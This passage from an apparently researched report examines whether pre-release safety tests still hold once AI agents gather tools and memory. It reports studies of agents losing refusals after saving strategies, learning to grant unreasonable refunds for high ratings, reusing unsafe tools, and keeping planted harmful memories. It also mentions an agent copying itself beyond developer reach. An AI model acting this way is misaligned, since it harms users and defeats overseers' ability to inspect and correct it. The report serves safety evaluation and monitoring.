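With 24 runs per checkpoint and a 50% chance of success, the standard error of the measured success rate is about 10 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is about 14. A rise from 40% to 50% would therefore be weak evidence of a real gain. Testing ten checkpoints and reporting the best one would also exaggerate the gain. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing a late checkpoint before seeing the scores, or by running the best one again.

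### Extrapolating the curve and adding a margin

Even a large test budget may be smaller than what a determined actor could spend, or than what an AI system could use over months. Evaluators can estimate performance at larger budgets by fitting a curve to the results so far, extending it and adding a margin for error. This method takes the least compute because it needs no new runs, but early results may not show where the curve will level off.

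Consider two learning curves of the kind that Singh and colleagues fitted, with $h = 1$ and cost $C$:

$$\text{gain} = A\,\frac{C}{C + C_{50}}.$$

In the first, the eventual gain $A$ is 30 points and $C_{50}$, the cost of reaching half of it, is \$50. In the second, $A$ is 80 points and $C_{50}$ is \$200. Up to a cost of \$50, the two differ by at most about 1.4 points, far less than the usual noise. At \$500, the first predicts a gain of 27 points and the second predicts 57.

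Assuming that the early rate of progress will continue can greatly overestimate later progress. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, measured how gains changed over long runs of models working on known software flaws. For one DeepSeek model, the average gain per 100 turns fell from 1.57 capabilities (out of 16) in turns 101–200 to 0.04 in turns 501–600. Had the earlier rate continued, the model would have gained more than six further capabilities over the next 400 turns.

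These are averages over many tasks, and a flat average can hide a few late breakthroughs like those in *EdgeBench*. For a harm pathway, a jump in performance at one difficult step may matter most.

Forecasts can also be too low. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. The next two models it reported on, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI. These trends describe successive models rather than one agent's learning curve, but both kinds of forecast are less reliable when they rest on a few early points. AISI also limited each of these tasks to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and says this limit understates what the models can do.

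A margin helps only if it is large enough and applied in the right place. In the example at the start of this section, doubling the measured rates at steps 4 and 5 would raise the overall estimate from 0.6% to 2.5%, still far below 6.3%. Doubling the overall estimate instead would give only 1.3%.

### A design that combines the methods

The following design for the five-step example uses 520 runs. It begins with 40 full-length runs from a clean start. Whenever an agent reaches step 4, the evaluators save the environment, the current context and all the artifacts. At the success rates given earlier, about 13 of the 40 runs would get that far. The evaluators select ten of these saved states at random and start four new runs from each. They then choose ten states from the runs that pass step 4 and do the same at step 5.

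If 13 of 40 full runs reach step 4, 20 of 40 continuations pass it and 16 of 40 pass step 5, the estimate for the whole pathway is

$$\frac{13}{40} \times \frac{20}{40} \times \frac{16}{40} = 6.5\%.$$

The rates can be multiplied because each one comes from states the agent reached itself. Statisticians call this approach multilevel splitting. The original 40 runs also continue to the end, which provides a check on the combined estimate. With these rates, two or three of them would complete the pathway, and a rate based on so few successes has a standard error of about 60% of its value. The combined estimate has a standard error of about a third of its value, or somewhat more because several runs share each starting state.

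The same ten states at each step are also used for comparisons. Every condition in the table keeps the environment as the original agent left it.

| What the agent starts with | Runs at each of the two steps | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Its own context and artifacts | 40 | Ability on arrival |
| A short factual briefing only | 40 | How much the agent's own context and artifacts contribute |
| The briefing, plus as many extra tokens as the original run had used | 40 | Whether longer effort could replace them |
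| The briefing and artifacts made by experts | 40 | How much better tools and notes could help |

These conditions account for 320 runs. With 40 runs per condition, a rise from 20% to 50% would be about three times its standard error, but a difference of 10 points could easily be due to chance. Adding more saved states would improve the comparison more than repeating runs from the same states, because repeats don't measure how much agents' states differ when they arrive at a step.

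The evaluators use a further 160 runs to test whether the gains carry over. For each step, they make held-out versions with different facts and run these 40 times with the saved artifacts and 40 times without. If the artifacts help only at the original step, the agent mainly learned about its surroundings. If they also help on the held-out versions, it has probably built something it could use elsewhere.

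The full-length runs can also test the extrapolation. Evaluators record results at a quarter, half and all of the token budget, and use the first two to predict the third before they look at it. If the actual result is 10 points higher than the prediction, a forecast for twice the budget needs a margin of at least 10 points. If agents are still improving when the budget ends, evaluators should report the measured rate as a minimum for agents with more resources.

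The 40 full-length runs would cost about \$6,700 at the median cost of a Zero Energy solve by GPT-6.2 Astra. If the other 480 runs cost a third as much each, the total would be about \$34,000. The simulation and the experts' work would probably cost much more than the runs.

If fewer than ten agents reach step 4, evaluators can add states prepared by experts, but they should report those results separately and compare them with results from any agents that reached the step on their own. If agents do better with the briefing than with their own notes, the higher success rate is also relevant to the risk, because an agent can stop using a bad note at any time.

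## Do safety tests made before release still hold after an agent has accumulated tools and memory?

Suppose a developer tests the billing agent before release, finds that it refuses to falsify invoices, and sells it to a hundred companies. Six months later, all hundred agents have the same weights, but each has its own notes, scripts and skills. The developer tested the model only with the inventory it had before release, so the agents in use may now be able to do things the tested agent could not, or may agree to things it refused.

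### What makes a developer test again

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, calls for new analysis at regular intervals and when particular models meet certain conditions. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the models it has released and some it uses only internally. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by a misaligned AI.

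Anthropic's policy has no rule about scaffolds, persistent memory or inherited artifacts. Anthropic could still consider them, because a Risk Report has to discuss any factor that matters to the risk. But an agent that gains ability by accumulating tools runs on a model Anthropic has already analysed, so it doesn't clearly trigger a separate analysis. Each Risk Report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If an agent built a dangerous tool just after that date, about seven months could pass before a report covered it.

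Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy came closer to covering improvements made without a new model. The first, from 2023, included a sixfold safety buffer and set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both with more general requirements, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be. It also required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements, which include better prompts, tools and scaffolds as well as further training. The current version has neither trigger.

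OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability that could lead to severe harm. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", without a person guiding each step. This judgment covers the model together with its tools, but does not specify whether people supplied those tools or the agent built them over weeks of work.

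OpenAI's newer proposals focus on training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. An agent that improves while its weights stay fixed involves no such run. OpenAI's rules may change soon. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

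These frameworks also have some legal force. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). California requires large developers to publish theirs and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, though it is unclear what counts as one. Vague commitments are therefore hard to enforce, and Stelling and colleagues found many of them. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. The scores predate Anthropic's complete rewrite of its framework in February 2026, and they measure what companies promised in writing, which may differ from what they do.

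Stelling and colleagues also argue that better scaffolding can require new safeguards even if the model has not changed. For the same reason, testing a model alone can understate what the full system can do.

### How large should a margin be?

Instead of retesting, a developer could allow for later gains by adding a margin to the pre-release test results. METR (2024) made an early attempt to estimate this margin. It ran agents on 195 tasks, including programming jobs, repairs to faulty servers and research questions. With a simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks, while the version that OpenAI had trained further by June 2023 succeeded on 30%.

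METR then gave the agent built around that model tools for browsing and editing files, and added a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose eight percentage points to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

METR took this as tentative evidence that a model already trained to act as an agent is hard to improve dramatically with a better scaffold. It still expected substantial room for improvement because it lacked full access to the weights, left out several obvious techniques, and used tasks that were not especially close to dangerous ones, where developers may have left more ability unused. However, METR had included some groups of tasks only because an early agent had solved at least one of them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents.

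Even an eight-point difference in the success rate per step can matter over a long pathway. If an agent passes each of five steps 30% of the time, given success at the earlier steps, it completes all five with probability $0.30^5 \approx 0.24\%$. At 38% per step, the probability is $0.38^5 \approx 0.79\%$, more than three times as high.

The study also measured only what skilled people could add to an agent in advance, not what an agent could build for itself over many tasks. Gains from what agents build themselves vary much more, as Singh and colleagues' chess experiments showed.

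METR used the study in its guide to evaluating models, but only for "very approximate" estimates of what more elicitation would achieve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists newer research on how different scaffolds affect its time-horizon measurements. There still seems to be no standard margin for gains an agent makes by itself after release.

### Ordinary experience can weaken refusals

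A capability margin doesn't help if the agent becomes more willing to do harm. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) define "misevolution" as self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful results. In one experiment, an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and recorded strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context.

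They ran a similar test on an agent after an automated search had optimised its control flow for programming exercises. The resulting procedure looked harmless. The agent wrote three answers independently, then combined them or chose among them. The table shows how often each agent refused harmful requests and how often an attack succeeded, meaning the agent produced what was requested.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a warning in the prompt |
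|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved strategies | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Saved strategies | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Optimised control flow | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Optimised control flow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

With the saved strategies, the agent neither refused nor produced working harmful code in 25% of cases. The fall in refusals therefore overstates the rise in harm, though a more capable model might have succeeded in some of those cases.

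Shao and colleagues traced the optimised agent's problem to the last step, when it chose among its attempts. The agent preferred detailed answers, so it would choose a full working version of a harmful program over one that only printed messages pretending to do the same thing. This preference helps with ordinary programming, but the search did not measure its effect on harmful requests.

It is less clear why the saved strategies reduced refusals. Shao and colleagues suggest that the agent relied on past experience uncritically. Telling it to treat memories as references and make its own decisions reversed about a quarter of the drop in refusals. The strategies may also have weakened refusals by filling the context with programming advice, which could make any request look like another programming job. A comparison with equally long advice from a textbook would help separate these explanations.

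### A sudden change after one reward

An agent can also learn a harmful rule from feedback. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and how well people had rated them. In one case, the records showed that reassuring patients had worked well. When a new patient reported having been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. None of the seven models made an unsafe choice without the records, but with the records the average unsafe rate was 71.8%. Adding a warning to the prompt to think independently lowered the rate to 51.4%.

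The researchers wrote these records themselves, so the figures measure how strongly misleading experience can affect a model, but not how often an agent would acquire it. In a smaller experiment, a customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B gained its experience over 100 rounds of simulated conversations, and the researchers tested it on ten requests every ten rounds.

The agent's behaviour stayed stable for the first 50 rounds but was much less safe by round 60. Between those two tests, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to associate refunds with good ratings. A developer who tested the agent at round 50 would have seen no warning. This is one simulated example with an older model, and ten requests give only a rough measurement, but it shows that behaviour can deteriorate too suddenly for occasional tests to reveal a trend.

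### Safe tools in unsafe hands

Tools create a different problem because an agent may build one for a harmless task and reuse it where the risks are greater. Shao and colleagues tested this by giving eight models 25 pairs of tasks. For example, an agent might first write a tool that unpacks an archive into a folder. In the second task, somebody has prepared an archive that will make a program without proper checks write files outside that folder.

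On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Another model judged what counted as unsafe. In 34.5% of all cases, the tool itself had a security flaw. In the other 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Inspecting every tool before saving it would have missed nearly half of the failures.

One agent wrote a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details, such as names and telephone numbers, from customer records. It then used the tool on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postal codes, which together can be enough to identify a patient. The tool worked as written, and a reviewer checking its code for the original job would probably have approved it.

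The 65.5% figure doesn't measure how much harm came from reuse, because an agent writing new code for the second task might often have made the same mistake. But with reuse, one flaw can affect every later task that calls the tool.

### When the agent keeps a program that has failed

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that an agent may keep using an unsafe tool after a test exposes the problem, depending on how the system chooses which version to run. They started with correct programs that checked a user's permission before every protected action. Language models then repeatedly edited the programs to make them run more efficiently.

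A typical improvement was to save the result of the permission check and repeat the check only when the user's access token changed. This passed all the original tests. The researchers then introduced delegated permission, where one user's access depends on another's. If the second user lost access, the first should have lost it too, but the first user's token didn't change, so the optimised program kept allowing actions it should have blocked. The original program remained correct.

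The researchers ran 48 series of edits with existing search software, including parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the system ranked the versions in its archive by their old test scores, it kept an unsafe program in 22 of the 48 series, all of them edited by GPT-5.6 Sol. It was still choosing the same unsafe programs after 100 iterations. Each of those 22 archives contained a correct alternative.

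When the system used current tests to choose from the same archives, it selected a fully correct program in all 48 cases. New combinations of events still exposed unsafe behaviour in 6 of those cases, so the updated tests were also incomplete.

A separate experiment with 72 series compared checking the program the model edits next with checking the program the agent runs now. Checking only the program to be edited left 22 unsafe programs in use, the same number as checking neither. Checking the program in use reduced that number to zero on the original tests.

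A failed program can also stay in use when the rules have not changed. If the current version fails a test and the model's two proposed replacements also fail, many systems keep the current version because nothing better is available. In 14 such cases, keeping it always left the agent unsafe, while restoring the original program always made the agent safe.

The experiment used small authorisation tasks with a correct starting program and reliable tests. An agent that writes all its own tools may have no correct program to return to. Still, the experiment shows that a system can find a failure and write a repair without putting the repair into use.

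### Do agents ever give up what they have gained?

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, that once a dangerous tool enters an agent's library and proves useful, it persists through all later generations. They call this an irreversible "capability ratchet".

Hermes is an open-source framework for agents that improve themselves. In a test of 40 attacks designed to plant harmful content in what a Hermes agent saves, all 40 persisted. The framework's security scanner blocked only 2.5% of attacks by this route. This is good evidence that saved material can survive when the system does little to remove it, but it doesn't show that the material can't be removed or that an agent will keep using every ability it acquires.

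Lin and colleagues describe changes to prompts and memories as reversible, unlike weight changes, which nobody can undo precisely. But a tool is normally a file too, so deleting it is no harder than deleting a note. A developer who has kept the old weights can also restore them, though this removes everything the model learned after they were saved.

Experiments on how agents use their artifacts also suggest that agents don't always become more capable as they accumulate them. Some models in Singh and colleagues' chess games hardly ever used what they had saved, and agents often write programs they run only once. A growing collection can make an agent worse at tasks it could already do, and some memory systems delete facts they should have kept.

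Zhang and colleagues' archives provide the most direct test because they differed only in the selection rule. Selecting programs by their old scores kept 22 unsafe ones, while selecting by current tests kept none. Whether unsafe programs persist therefore depends at least partly on how developers design the system.

The claim is more plausible for what an agent stores than for what it can do in practice. Agents often keep old files but may not open or benefit from them. An assessor still can't ignore an unused tool, because a small change to the instructions can make a model start using its memory, as Anthropic found with Sonnet 4.6. A developer may also connect the same folder to a better model later.

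### What it costs to inspect and undo changes

Artifacts have an important advantage over weights because people can read them. Anyone who opens the file can see a note telling the agent to skip a permission check, but the same habit would be much harder to find in a model's weights.

Reading everything an agent has accumulated can take a long time. At 400 lines an hour, one reviewer would need about 20 hours to read the 8,237 lines of tool code that Claude Opus 5 built up for NetHack, and that covers only one agent playing one game. Some harmful notes also look innocent. For example, the note "Customers who receive refunds give high ratings" may be true, and the danger comes from how the agent acts on it.

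Shao and colleagues propose, but did not test, an automated check in which software scans each new tool for known flaws and a model reviews the tool again whenever the agent uses it for a new purpose. The model's review addresses the problem of sound tools being used unsafely, but it adds a model call for each new use.

Researchers tested whether models could recognise malicious code in tools from the internet. They hid such code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples. Qwen3-235B refused to turn a project into a tool in only 7.3% of cases. When the prompt told it to assess safety first, it refused in 69.0% of cases but still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects.

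Rollback means returning to an earlier version of an artifact. It requires a record of old versions, which Anthropic's hosted agents already keep for their notes. It also requires retesting the old version, because in Zhang and colleagues' experiments some versions that had passed the old tests failed under the new permission rules. If every old version fails, the system has to pause until it has one that passes.

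A separate study by Zhang and colleagues shows that rollback can preserve some of the benefits of self-improvement. Systems that rolled back only to versions that passed the current tests ended with fully correct programs that cost over 43% less to run than the originals. That saving excludes the cost of testing. For example, if testing cost as much as serving 1,000 requests with the original program, the new program would have to serve about 2,300 requests before it saved anything overall.

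Deleting the whole inventory is simpler and removes hidden problems along with known ones, but the agent also loses everything useful it has learned. Neither deletion nor rollback can reverse a payment the agent has already made or retrieve data it has already sent.

### Retesting and monitoring agents in use

A developer can also repeat the safety tests after release. Testing on fixed dates is easy to organise, but how much an agent learns in a month depends on how much it works. The customer-service agent changed between rounds 50 and 60, which a busy agent could complete in an afternoon. Retesting makes more sense after a set number of tasks, after large changes to the inventory, and whenever the agent's rules or permissions change.

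Small tests take few resources but miss many problems. If an agent behaves unsafely on 10% of relevant requests, a test with ten such requests will find no problem about 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. It takes 29 requests to reduce the chance of missing the problem to below 5%.

The hundred billing agents also have different inventories, so a good result for one is weak evidence about the others. If five of them have become unsafe and the developer tests ten at random, the sample has a 58% chance of including none of the five. Testing all hundred on a few dozen requests each would be affordable, but repeating the 520-run capability assessment for all of them, at about $34,000 each, would cost $3.4 million for a single harm pathway.

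Monitoring can catch problems between tests. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a long-running model failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests and monitoring before restoring access. Monitoring can also take a lot of compute. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

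All these measures require the developer to have access to the agent's files and be able to stop it. That is a reasonable assumption when the agent runs on the developer's own servers. But a customer who runs an agent privately may not let the developer read its notes, and an agent that had copied itself to outside computers could keep its tools and notes where the developer couldn't inspect or delete them. In those cases, the tests before release have to cover what the agent might accumulate later, because the developer may not get another chance to test it.
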